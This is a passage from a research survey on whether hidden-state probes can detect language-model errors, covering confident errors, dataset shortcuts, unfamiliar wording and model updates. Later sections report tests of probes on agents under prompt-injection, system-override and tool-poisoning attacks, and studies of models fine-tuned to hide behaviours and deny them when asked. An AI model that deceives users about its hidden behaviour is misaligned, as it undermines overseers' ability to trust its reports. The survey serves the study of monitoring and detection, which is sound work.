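Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by the model's internal behaviour, so part of their result may follow from the definition. They classed an error as associated if it depended on the subject at least as strongly as a typical correct answer does, and then found that associated errors resemble correct answers internally. They concede that this makes the similar attention patterns unsurprising. As independent support, they cite tests in which corrupting the hidden states of the subject's name or of the last token affected associated errors about as much as correct answers. But information about the subject reaches the last token through the same attention that they blocked when sorting the errors, so these tests are only partly independent.

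The low AUROC is less circular, because the split fixes only one aspect of the model's computation, while a probe reads thousands of numbers and could have used any other difference between associated errors and correct answers. The sorting rule may even have helped the probe. Every associated error lies above the average dependence of correct answers, while many correct answers lie below it, so a probe that could read the strength of dependence would have a small advantage. The probe still reached only 0.69, which is evidence that associated errors and correct answers overlap, at least in the last layer. The probe read no other layer, and CH-Wang and colleagues got their best results from middle layers on most tasks.

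The first version of the paper had a blunter title, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025), and concluded that models do not encode truthfulness in their internal states. The revised version claims only that hidden states primarily reflect recall. An AUROC of 0.69 fits the revised claim better because it is well above chance. Both versions cover only short factual completions.

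### Errors that the model repeats

Errors can also be sorted without looking inside the model. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely token with 15 more answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which allows moderate variation. The paper calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples have the same meaning as the original, and an inconsistent error if even one differs. In one example, a model always names aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal, a mistake that also appears on many websites (the correct answer is magnesium). In another, it always answers "new moon" when asked which moon appears when the Earth is between the moon and the sun.

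They counted both types on TriviaQA:

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
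| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

The number of self-consistent errors rises steeply up to 7 or 8 billion parameters and then falls somewhat, but inconsistent errors fall faster, so the self-consistent share of errors grows with each increase in model size. The exact shares depend on the sampling temperature, since a higher one would produce more varied answers and therefore fewer self-consistent errors. The number of samples matters less, because the count of self-consistent errors changed little after about ten samples.

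To compare how detectable the two types are, Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each, with equal numbers of errors and correct answers. The probe was a small neural network reading the last token at whichever layer did best on validation data. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
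| Answer probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition, because self-consistent errors are those whose samples all agreed in meaning. Its score can fall below 0.5 because the samples for some correct answers do vary in meaning. The definition doesn't force the probe's score down, so its drop from 0.92 to 0.79 is more informative. The probe is weaker on self-consistent errors but can still detect some of them. Over four models and two datasets, probes tested on the dataset they were trained on scored 0.75 to 0.86 on these errors.

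The results also match the prediction about training data. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other scored 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors. In seven of the eight comparisons, these probes showed a wider gap between the two types of error than probes tested on the dataset they were trained on. Tan and colleagues also found that different models seldom share self-consistent errors, and they propose adding a probe on a second model, which a later section covers.

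In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) ran a stricter test on questions that require a calculation from company filings. Three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters answered about 6,100 questions from the FinQA dataset, and Wang sampled eight more answers to each question. For Qwen3-8B, 19% of all answers were wrong even though all eight samples agreed with them. Wang compared these errors only with correct answers that were also unanimous, so that disagreement between samples could not reveal the errors. Probes reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best signal from token probabilities or the model's judgement of its own answer. The image-caption verifier CLOSE gave a similar result for objects that a model affirmed with equal confidence.

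So hidden states do contain information about some confident errors. But a probe that Wang trained on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights still reached 0.625 in a pilot on 800 questions, so part of the score comes from surface features of the text. Most of the probe's advantage remained when it read the hidden state before the model had written anything, which suggests that it mainly learned which questions the model tends to get wrong. The advantage disappeared when Wang moved the probe between FinQA and a second financial dataset. These results fit a verifier that learns the generator's weak areas from outside labels.

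### How the mix of errors sets the score

If a verifier detects some types of error much better than others, its overall AUROC depends on how common each type is. Let s be the score of a fixed verifier, C a random correct answer and E a random error. A share πₖ of all errors belongs to type k, Eₖ is a random error of that type, and Aₖ is the AUROC for that type against the same correct answers. Since a random error belongs to type k with probability πₖ,

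AUROC = P(s(E) > s(C)) = Σ πₖ P(s(Eₖ) > s(C)) = Σ πₖ Aₖ

With ties counted as half, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each type of error, weighted by each type's share of the errors. If a verifier has an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones, its overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.88 when 80% of errors are unassociated, but 0.3 × 0.93 + 0.7 × 0.69 = 0.76 when only 30% are. The same verifier therefore looks good on one dataset and mediocre on another, even though its AUROC for each type of error is the same on both.

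This is an illustration, because the formula needs both scores from the same probe, and the two published scores come from probes trained separately. A single probe trained on both types of error would probably do worse. When Cheang and colleagues trained one on a mixture, its AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of the growing share of self-consistent errors. On TriviaQA, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.93 on inconsistent errors and 0.79 on self-consistent ones. If those scores held for every Llama model, the rise in the self-consistent share from 5% to 32% would lower the overall AUROC by only about 0.04. However, a small drop in overall AUROC can accompany a large change in the errors that get through. Suppose a verifier catches 80% of inconsistent errors and 30% of self-consistent ones. It would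 miss 160 of 800 inconsistent errors and 140 of 200 self-consistent ones, so self-consistent errors would make up 20% of all errors but 47% of those the user sees.

### Detection in larger models

An older experiment seems to show directly that better models make errors that are harder to detect. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on facts written as subject, relation and object, so they knew exactly which facts each model had seen. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched no object listed for that subject and relation in the training data. Larger models that trained for longer hallucinated less, but detectors scored lower on the errors that remained.

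This is hard to interpret because of the score they used, AUC-PR, which is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged answers that are errors) against recall (the share of errors that the detector flags). A detector that scores at random has an AUC-PR roughly equal to the error rate, so it gets about 0.5 when half the answers are wrong and 0.05 when one in twenty is. The score therefore tends to fall as the generator improves, even if the detector separates errors from correct answers just as well. Hron and colleagues incorrectly write in one caption that AUC-PR does not depend on the proportion of hallucinations. In their discussion of limitations, they acknowledge that the imbalance between errors and correct answers strongly affected the detectors.

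Evidence since then supports a narrower claim. Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors make up a larger share of bigger models' errors. It is less clear that errors of a given type become harder to detect as models grow. Between Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, the probe's AUROC on self-consistent errors fell from 0.83 to 0.75 on SciQ but hardly changed on TriviaQA (0.86 and 0.85). The models compared are also much smaller than the largest now in use.

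### What models learn about their own accuracy

If labels can teach a verifier about errors that the generator does not recognise, how far does that learning generalise? Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They added a linear probe at the end of each model and small sets of extra weights that changed the hidden states, which gave the method more freedom than an ordinary verifier has.

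They compared the predictions with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

Here p is the model's probability distribution over the M options and H is its entropy. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't. A predictor that relies on consistency will be badly wrong whenever the model gives a high probability to a wrong answer.

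The test questions came from topics that were not in the training data. The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. But on medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On many questions where the model consistently chose a wrong option, it predicted a high accuracy. Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency.

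Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical test covered new specialties. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine questions, the predictions followed consistency too. Across 38,581 test questions, the less similar a question was to the training questions, the more the prediction tended to follow consistency instead of accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

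This supports both the blind-spot view and its limit. On inputs similar to the training data, a model can learn from labels where it goes wrong, even when it is confident. On less similar inputs, it relies on how settled its answer is, which doesn't help it detect confident errors. However, the models in this experiment made their predictions before answering, so they could not use any signal that appears only at the answer tokens, where Orgad and colleagues found that probes work best.

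### Confident errors are not all false beliefs

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question from errors that recur whatever the phrasing. Sampling the same prompt 15 times cannot separate the two, so a repeated wrong answer does not necessarily reflect a belief. The argument that a verifier shares the model's blind spots is most plausible for errors that survive rephrasing, because an answer that changes with the wording suggests that the model also has access to the right one.

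Errors of the other kind are common in at least some settings. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which models choose between two scientists and also answer two direct questions about the facts that decide the choice. In one setting, Claude answered both direct questions correctly for 76% of items but chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors.

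In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found similar errors in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They collected questions that a model answered correctly when asked directly but got wrong when the prompt was worded differently. Steering, or altering hidden states while the model generates its answer, reduced these errors by up to 22%. The improvement was below 8% where the model had never shown that it knew the answer. Some general methods for reducing errors performed well on average but failed disproportionately when a model was highly certain of a wrong answer despite knowing the right one. A probe trained on such cases beat the general methods by 1 to 5%. Including such cases in the training data therefore seems to shrink some blind spots slightly.

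Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) divide errors into four groups in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. In a knowledge deficit, the model has no clear answer even when it looks in the right place. With wrong knowledge, it has a clear answer that is false. With context distraction, it has the right knowledge, but something in the prompt leads it to a different association. With unstable inference, several answers or lines of reasoning compete, and small changes decide between them. Only wrong knowledge matches the false beliefs in the overlap argument. For errors of this kind, the researchers expect comparison with outside evidence to work best and measures of uncertainty to fail.

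The table shows each group's share on four benchmarks and the AUROCs of three detectors on Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K contains school math problems, DROP tests reading and simple calculation, and in ScientistQA, models choose between two scientists.

| | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP | ScientistQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | 48% | 7% | 9% | 5% |
| Knowledge deficit | 37% | 21% | 24% | 43% |
| Context distraction | 11% | 47% | 57% | 35% |
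| Unstable inference | 2% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| SAPLMA (hidden states) | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Keyword perturbation | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

SAPLMA does well on TriviaQA, where nearly half the errors come from wrong knowledge, and worst on ScientistQA, where wrong knowledge is rare. A simple version of the blind-spot view would predict that a hidden-state verifier does worst on TriviaQA. This does not refute the view, because the benchmarks differ in many other ways, and a probe can score well on trivia by detecting obscure questions. The labels for the causes of errors are also rough. Tong and colleagues assigned them after the fact, using repeated answers and separate tests of what the model knew, with different rules for each benchmark, and they caution that the shares are not strictly comparable. TriviaQA is also a problem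 for their own account. Keyword perturbation should work best against distraction, but it scores highest on TriviaQA, where distraction causes only 11% of errors.

The overlap argument also does not cover keyword perturbation, because it concerns only the hidden states from a single run. In one example, a prompt describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars, and the model must choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The model picks Clapton, although he was associated with the All-Stars. The detector of Tong and colleagues blanks out the keyword that most affects the choice and checks how the answer changes. If "Warner Bros. Records" had misled the model, removing it gives the All-Stars clue more influence and the answer changes to Stewart. If the original answer was right, removing its main support tends to leave neither option clearly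 favored.

A classifier trained on the model's reactions to altered prompts reached an AUROC of 0.91 on the ScientistQA questions for which the model could demonstrably recall the relevant facts, compared with 0.67 for SAPLMA. To judge an answer, it uses only the same generator's runs on altered prompts, with no outside evidence. Errors that look like correct answers in one run can therefore behave differently from them when the prompt is altered. The method needs many extra runs for each answer, so it loses much of a probe's advantage in compute.

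### An argument from logic

In the blog post *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) argues that no probe can capture truth in general. The argument adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for all its own sentences. A probe that labels sentences true or false would be wrong about the sentence "The probe labels this sentence false", because the sentence is false if the probe labels it true and true if the probe labels it false.

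A probe that gives scores between 0 and 1 avoids the simplest version of this problem. It can consistently give "This sentence is not true" a score of 0.5, because the score x must satisfy x = 1 − x. But no score is consistent for "This sentence scores below 0.5." If it scores below 0.5, it is true and should score high, and if it scores 0.5 or more, it is false and should score low.

Jansma tried this on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 labelled sentences. The probe classified 94% of 36 ordinary test sentences correctly but gave erratic scores to the paradoxical sentences. It correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone was not the problem.

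The argument proves that no probe can be right about every sentence, but it has almost no bearing on ordinary factual errors. It guarantees failure only on sentences that refer to the probe's own output, so a probe could still catch every mistake in a date of birth or a sum. The argument also doesn't depend on the probe reading the generator's hidden states. The same construction works against a separate model, a database or a human fact-checker, as long as someone can write a sentence about the verdict it will give.

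## The view that the verifier learns patterns of its training data

A verifier is trained to separate the errors in one dataset from the correct answers. Any feature that differs between the two groups, such as the topic, the phrasing or the way someone made up the false examples, will help it do this, even if the feature has nothing to do with truth. On this view, a verifier with a high score may only have learned what errors look like in its training data. Its score should then fall when the wording, topic or task changes, even if the facts stay the same.

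The fall can be large. Suppose a probe responds to a single feature, which is present in a share p of errors and a share q of correct answers. With ties counted as half, its score is

AUROC = 1/2 + (p − q) / 2

If 90% of errors and 10% of correct answers in the training data have the feature, the probe scores 0.9. On new data where the feature is equally common in both groups, the probe scores 0.5. If 30% of errors and 70% of correct answers in the new data have the feature, it scores 0.3, which is worse than guessing. Testing on held-out answers from the original dataset would not reveal the problem, because the feature predicts errors there too.

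Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that classifiers like SAPLMA failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. Adding "not" reverses whether a statement is true but changes little else, so a classifier that had learned to recognise truth should have classified the negated statements correctly too.

### What a difference between averages can contain

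Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, examined what probes pick up in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used three datasets that supply both factual and hallucinated answers, so the models read these answers instead of writing their own. For each model and dataset, they averaged the hidden states of the hallucinated answers (μ₁) and of the factual answers (μ₀), always at the last token, and took the difference δ = μ₁ − μ₀. They then compared classifiers that use more or less of the hidden state:

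| What the classifier uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along δ only | 0.834 |
| δ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Whole hidden state, no penalty on large weights | 0.928 |
| Whole hidden state, with penalty | 0.952 |
| Whole hidden state with δ removed | 0.499 |

One direction out of about 4,000 provides roughly three quarters of the best probe's advantage over chance. Small neural networks did no better than the penalised logistic regression, so the extra complexity of many published detectors helps little on this kind of data.

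A logistic regression would give the result in the bottom row on any dataset, so that result is not proof that δ is essential. Removing δ makes the two groups' averages identical in the training data. When all weights are zero, the slope of the training loss is proportional to the difference between these averages, so it is also zero. Because the loss is convex, a point with zero slope is a minimum. Zero weights are therefore the best fit, and the classifier gives every answer the same score.

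What δ represents is a separate question. If a hidden state encodes features along directions v₁, v₂ and so on, then

δ = d₁v₁ + d₂v₂ + …

where dⱼ is the difference between the two groups' average values of feature j. Falsehood may be one of these features. Vagueness, tone and anything else that distinguishes made-up answers from real ones may be others. Pairing factual and hallucinated answers to the same question is a good way to cancel out topic and difficulty, but it does not cancel out differences in how people or models composed the two sets of answers. (A later section covers such flaws in benchmarks.)

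Lee and colleagues defend their interpretation with three findings. Answer length alone gave AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61, which rules out length as a shortcut. The pattern also appeared in all three models, but they were given the same datasets, so a flaw in the data would affect them all. Their best evidence is an intervention on Qwen2.5-7B. Strengthening δ in the hidden states made the model choose fewer true answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and removing δ made it choose more. But δ also came from TruthfulQA, so the intervention could also have shifted the model towards the style of that dataset's false answers.

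The direction also depends heavily on the dataset. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.12 between datasets, but 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories. Lee and colleagues conclude that different types of hallucination have different directions. But the two halves of TruthfulQA also share the process that produced their false answers, so the comparison cannot show whether the directions differ because of the type of error or because of a quirk of the dataset. Probes on Mistral 7B that were adapted to a new dataset with 500 labelled examples still averaged 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on that dataset.

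The strongest evidence for this view is a small pilot in the paper's limitations section. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered TruthfulQA's 817 questions and got 370 wrong. A probe scored 0.943 on the dataset's ready-made answers, but the direction δ derived from those answers scored 0.477 on the model's own answers. Because the questions and the model were the same, a direction that represented error itself should have scored much higher.

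### From composed statements to the model's own answers

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, studied the same move from composed to generated text in more detail. They first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and got almost the same accuracy for SAPLMA on Llama 2 7B (83%), then made the test harder in two stages.

Random substitution had made many of the original false statements absurd, such as one about a zebra that flies. The researchers replaced them with false statements that were plausible to the model. For each fact, they inserted every alternative value from the table into the sentence and measured how surprising each version was to the model. They kept a fact only if the true version was among the least surprising 10%, which they took as a sign that the model had learned it. They then drew the false version from alternatives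 that were at most 10% more surprising than the true version.

For the second stage, they had the model answer trivia questions ten times each and kept only the questions it got right about half the time. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers. The table gives SAPLMA's accuracy at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, on topics or quiz sources that were not in its training data:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
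|---|---|---|
| Original statements | Original statements | 83% |
| Original statements | Plausible statements | 74% |
| Plausible statements | Plausible statements | 77% |
| Generated answers | Generated answers | 59% |

The middle rows are fairly encouraging for verifiers, because a classifier trained on crude falsehoods did nearly as well on subtle ones, on average, as a classifier trained on subtle ones. But the results varied widely by topic. For the classifier trained on the original statements, accuracy fell only from 92% to 89% on cities but from 79% to 58% on animals (the new animal set had just 116 statements).

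The classifier in the last row was trained and tested on generated answers, so its 59% does not come from a failure to transfer. Classifiers trained on the original statements also did poorly on the generated answers, and adjusting the cut-off didn't help. Servedio and colleagues conclude that such classifiers are inadequate for judging a model's own output.

Their selection of questions made the test unusually hard. Each question had about as many right answers as wrong ones, so recognising difficult questions could not help a classifier. Ordinarily, a verifier can use a question's difficulty to predict errors, as Orgad and colleagues' probes did before the model had written any answer. The errors here also varied from one sample to the next. Tan and colleagues found such errors easy to detect when they came from different questions than the correct answers, so part of the usual success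 in detecting them may come from judging the question. But SAPLMA read only the last token of each response, where the signal is often weaker than at the words that state the answer, so a probe could probably achieve more than 59%.

### When only the wording changes

In the studies so far, both the content and the form of the answers changed. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tried to change only the form. They started with Azaria and Mitchell's statements and questions and answers from three benchmarks. They added increasing amounts of typos and stray punctuation, translated the text into French and Spanish, and rearranged sentences into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They also negated statements and reversed the labels to match.

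They used perplexity to estimate how far each altered text was from the model's pre-training data:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model gives to each token uᵢ. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. High perplexity means the text is unlike what the model learned to predict. For OLMo, a model whose training data is public, the researchers confirmed that perplexity closely tracked how often the phrases of a statement appeared in that data.

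They measured how well three methods separated true statements from false ones. Two were classifiers on the hidden state of the last token, one linear and one a small neural network like SAPLMA. The third, P(True), uses no hidden states. In all, they trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

On the original statements, all three methods had AUROCs of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. On the other three datasets, the neural network started at 0.75 or higher. Separability fell as perplexity rose on every dataset and with every method. Haller and colleagues summarise each fall as the slope of a line relating AUROC to perplexity, after standardisation. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the slope was −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural network and −0.64 for P(True). The neural network's steepest slope on this model was −1.76, on MMLU, a set of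 exam questions. Across models, the neural network's slope ranged from −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested. A steeper slope means faster deterioration, but the slopes are not losses in AUROC, which cannot exceed 1.

### Whether the verifier or the model fails

A verifier can fail on altered text because the probe looks for the wrong pattern, or because the hidden states no longer separate true from false. Retraining helps to tell these cases apart. Let A be a probe's AUROC on the original data, F its AUROC on the new data without retraining, and R the AUROC of a probe retrained on the new data. Then

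A − F = (A − R) + (R − F)

Retraining recovers the second part of the loss, R − F, but not the first, A − R. If probes only learn the patterns of one dataset, most of the loss should be in R − F.

Haller and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same altered text, so they measured A − R. Their results are therefore evidence that the model's own representation of truth weakens when the text looks unfamiliar. The fall in P(True), which doesn't depend on any trained probe, also supports this, as does the finding that results on MMLU questions the model normally answered correctly deteriorated at least as quickly as results on the full set.

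Some of the loss may have other causes. A typo in a name or number can destroy the information needed to judge a statement. Yoda's word order puts a different word at the end, and the probes read only the last token, so the information may still be elsewhere in the sentence. Translation is harder to fit into the explanation because it barely raised perplexity but reduced separability more than the other changes did. This suggests that perplexity does not capture something important about familiarity.

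Negation gave the opposite result. A retrained neural network separated true from false as accurately on negated statements as on the originals. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that classifiers failed on negation without retraining, so in this case the loss is in R − F. The model still represented which statements were true, but the old classifier relied on a pattern that didn't carry over to negated statements.

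Both kinds of failure therefore occur. More varied training data can help a probe that has learned too narrow a pattern, but it cannot restore information that the hidden states have lost. The study also used statements that people had written and software had altered. A generator rarely writes typos, so unfamiliar wording is more likely to appear in a user's question than in the answer a verifier judges.

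### Attacks on agents

Agents are models that act by calling tools, such as a program that sends an email or makes a bank transfer. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes only on ordinary runs of three agents, then tested the probes on runs where the agents were under attack. Each probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state just before the agent wrote its tool call. A step counted as an error if its tool calls did not match the reference solution, for example because the agent chose the wrong tool or gave it the wrong arguments. The attacks included system override, tool poisoning and prompt injection, in which the data an agent reads contains malicious instructions.

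The table compares the AUROCs of the probes with those of entropy, a simple measure of how uncertain the model was about each token of the call:

| Model | Method | No attack | Prompt injection | System override | Tool poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Probe | 0.621 | 0.642 | 0.575 | 0.642 |
| | Entropy | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.782 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Probe | 0.695 | 0.702 | 0.431 | 0.731 |
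| | Entropy | 0.736 | 0.763 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| GLM 9B | Probe | 0.699 | 0.676 | 0.621 | 0.711 |
| | Entropy | 0.718 | 0.723 | 0.711 | 0.733 |

System override lowered the probe's score for every model. For Qwen2.5 14B, the probe had been a modest error detector, but under the override it tended to rate errors as safer than correct calls. Entropy hardly changed. This pattern would be expected if, as in the single-feature example, the probe relied on a cue whose link to errors had reversed, but the researchers did not identify such a cue.

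The other two attacks had little effect on the probes, so a change in conditions does not always make them fail. The probes were also weak to begin with. Bhandari and Lingthep compared them with simple measures of uncertainty 72 times, and only six comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. All six were for Qwen2.5 14B under system override. Each cell of the table covers only about 270 to 380 steps from fewer than 100 tasks, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

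### Lies under instruction and lies from training

Research on lie detection offers one of the most careful tests of whether a probe works beyond its training examples, although a lie differs from an honest error. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares models that lie because a prompt tells them to with models that lie because of their training. For the first kind, the researchers used trivia questions whose answers the models knew. For the second, they fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models into 13 versions with hidden behaviours. One version treats the user as female, for example by choosing feminine forms when it translates into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. To check that a version held its hidden belief, the researchers looked for the belief in its written reasoning and discarded any run without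 a clear sign of it.

They tested two probes. The Apollo probe learns from facts that follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and it reads the tokens of the reply. The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it has just lied and reads the hidden state at its yes or no. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5. These are medians:

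| Probe | Measure | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The AUROCs fell less than the balanced accuracies, so part of the failure comes from the cut-off, which the researchers had set so that each probe flagged 1% of ordinary replies. At that cut-off, the Apollo probe performed close to chance on trained lies, although it still ranked them above honest replies fairly often.

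The researchers retrained the probes for every fine-tuned model, so the probes were not out of date, but the training examples always came from prompted lies. To find out whether fine-tuning or the type of lie caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues prompted models to conceal the user's gender without fine-tuning them. The Apollo probe still scored near chance, so it evidently could not detect this type of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the fine-tuned models.

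A language model that read the fine-tuned models' written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected examples whose reasoning revealed the lie. In a comparison of 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all the detectors were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. It is not known whether this also holds for trained lies, because all 13 fine-tuned versions came from two closely related models of the same size.

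### Playing a role

A prompt can also change what a model asserts without changing any facts. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, a forum post with preliminary results, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models called 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, up from 3% to 6% without the role. The readings of linear truth probes also moved towards "true". A verifier that used such a probe would be more likely to accept these falsehoods.

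Ghosh then removed the probes' truth directions from the hidden states, which reduced the role's effect on the answers by at most 13%. A probe at the position of the answer had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the model's answers, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The role seems to affect the probe's reading and the answer mostly through separate mechanisms. Ghosh is fairly confident that the readings shift but less sure how.

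*When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Overall, the probes still classified a historical character's false beliefs as false while the model played that character. The forum summary, *When role playing do models believe what they say*, describes a control that compared falsehoods people of the period believed with falsehoods on the same topics that they would have rejected. Both kinds are false today, so any difference in the probes' readings must come from the role. The two studies may be compatible, since a probe's reading can move towards "true" without crossing the cut-off.

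### Evidence that verifiers do transfer

Many verifiers work on at least some datasets they were not trained on, so they must have learned more than the quirks of one dataset. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on one of four question-answering datasets and tested them on the other three. Three of the datasets contain open factual questions, and the fourth has multiple-choice questions on professional subjects. The detectors were small neural networks with 3 to 37 million parameters, much larger than a logistic regression. For the transfer tests, the researchers always read layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because choosing the best layer for each test set would have given the detectors information about that test set.

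When the detector read both the question and the answer, most AUROCs on new datasets were between 0.75 and 0.93. In the main experiments, where training and test data came from the same dataset and the researchers chose the best layer, the scores for this model were 0.87 to 0.94. Training on all four datasets together also worked well on each. These results are evidence against the idea that a verifier learns only the formatting or phrasing of its training set.

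These results also seem to conflict with the nearly perpendicular directions that Lee and colleagues found. But those directions came from ready-made answers, while Bhatnagar and colleagues used answers the model had written. A detector can also combine many directions, so it may transfer even when the differences between averages do not point the same way.

What transfers is less certain. Detectors that read only the question reached 0.72 to 0.88 on most new datasets. Without an answer to read, they must have learned which questions the model tends to get wrong, perhaps from signs that the model has little information about the subject. Such signs would help across many sets of factual questions, but much less with a slip in arithmetic or a confident mistake about a familiar subject. A later section covers how much of this information the question provides without hidden states.

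This would also explain why Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred mainly between tasks that require similar skills. Yax and colleagues found that the signal that carried over to new subjects mostly reflected how settled the model's answer was. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the view, in which a verifier learns a pattern that holds across a family of tasks and can fail outside it.

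### When the generator changes

Developers update their models regularly, and each update changes the hidden states that a verifier takes as input. A direct test of this view would be to train a verifier on a model's errors, fine-tune the model, and then apply the verifier unchanged.

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will complete a task correctly. On OLMo3-7B, a probe trained after 200,000 steps of pre-training still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final model. On Apertus-8B, early probes scored 0.716 to 0.768 on later versions. The score of a different design, which trains small sets of extra weights, fell from 0.67 to 0.56. The paper attributes the successful transfer to a property of the architecture that does not depend on the weights. A simpler explanation is that some questions are hard for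 a model at every stage of its training, and a probe that recognises them will keep working.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a clearer loss from reinforcement learning. The probes in this experiment read information the model holds about its prompt, and do not detect errors. As the model trained on coding tasks, the score of a probe fixed at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe retrained at each stage fell only to 0.792. Retraining therefore recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 loss (A − F in the earlier notation), or about half.

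The position of the probe matters too. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Its probes detect information about who wrote a text. It measures their success by d′, the distance between the average scores of two groups in standard deviations. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

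Moving a probe between the two versions of a model lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on the tokens of the text itself, averaged across models. If d′ started at 2, this would lower the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.90. At the position where the model forms its answer, the probes transferred only in part, and for Gemma 3 4B they failed almost completely on newspaper text. Error verifiers usually read hidden states at or near the answer, so post-training may degrade them more than the results on ordinary text suggest.

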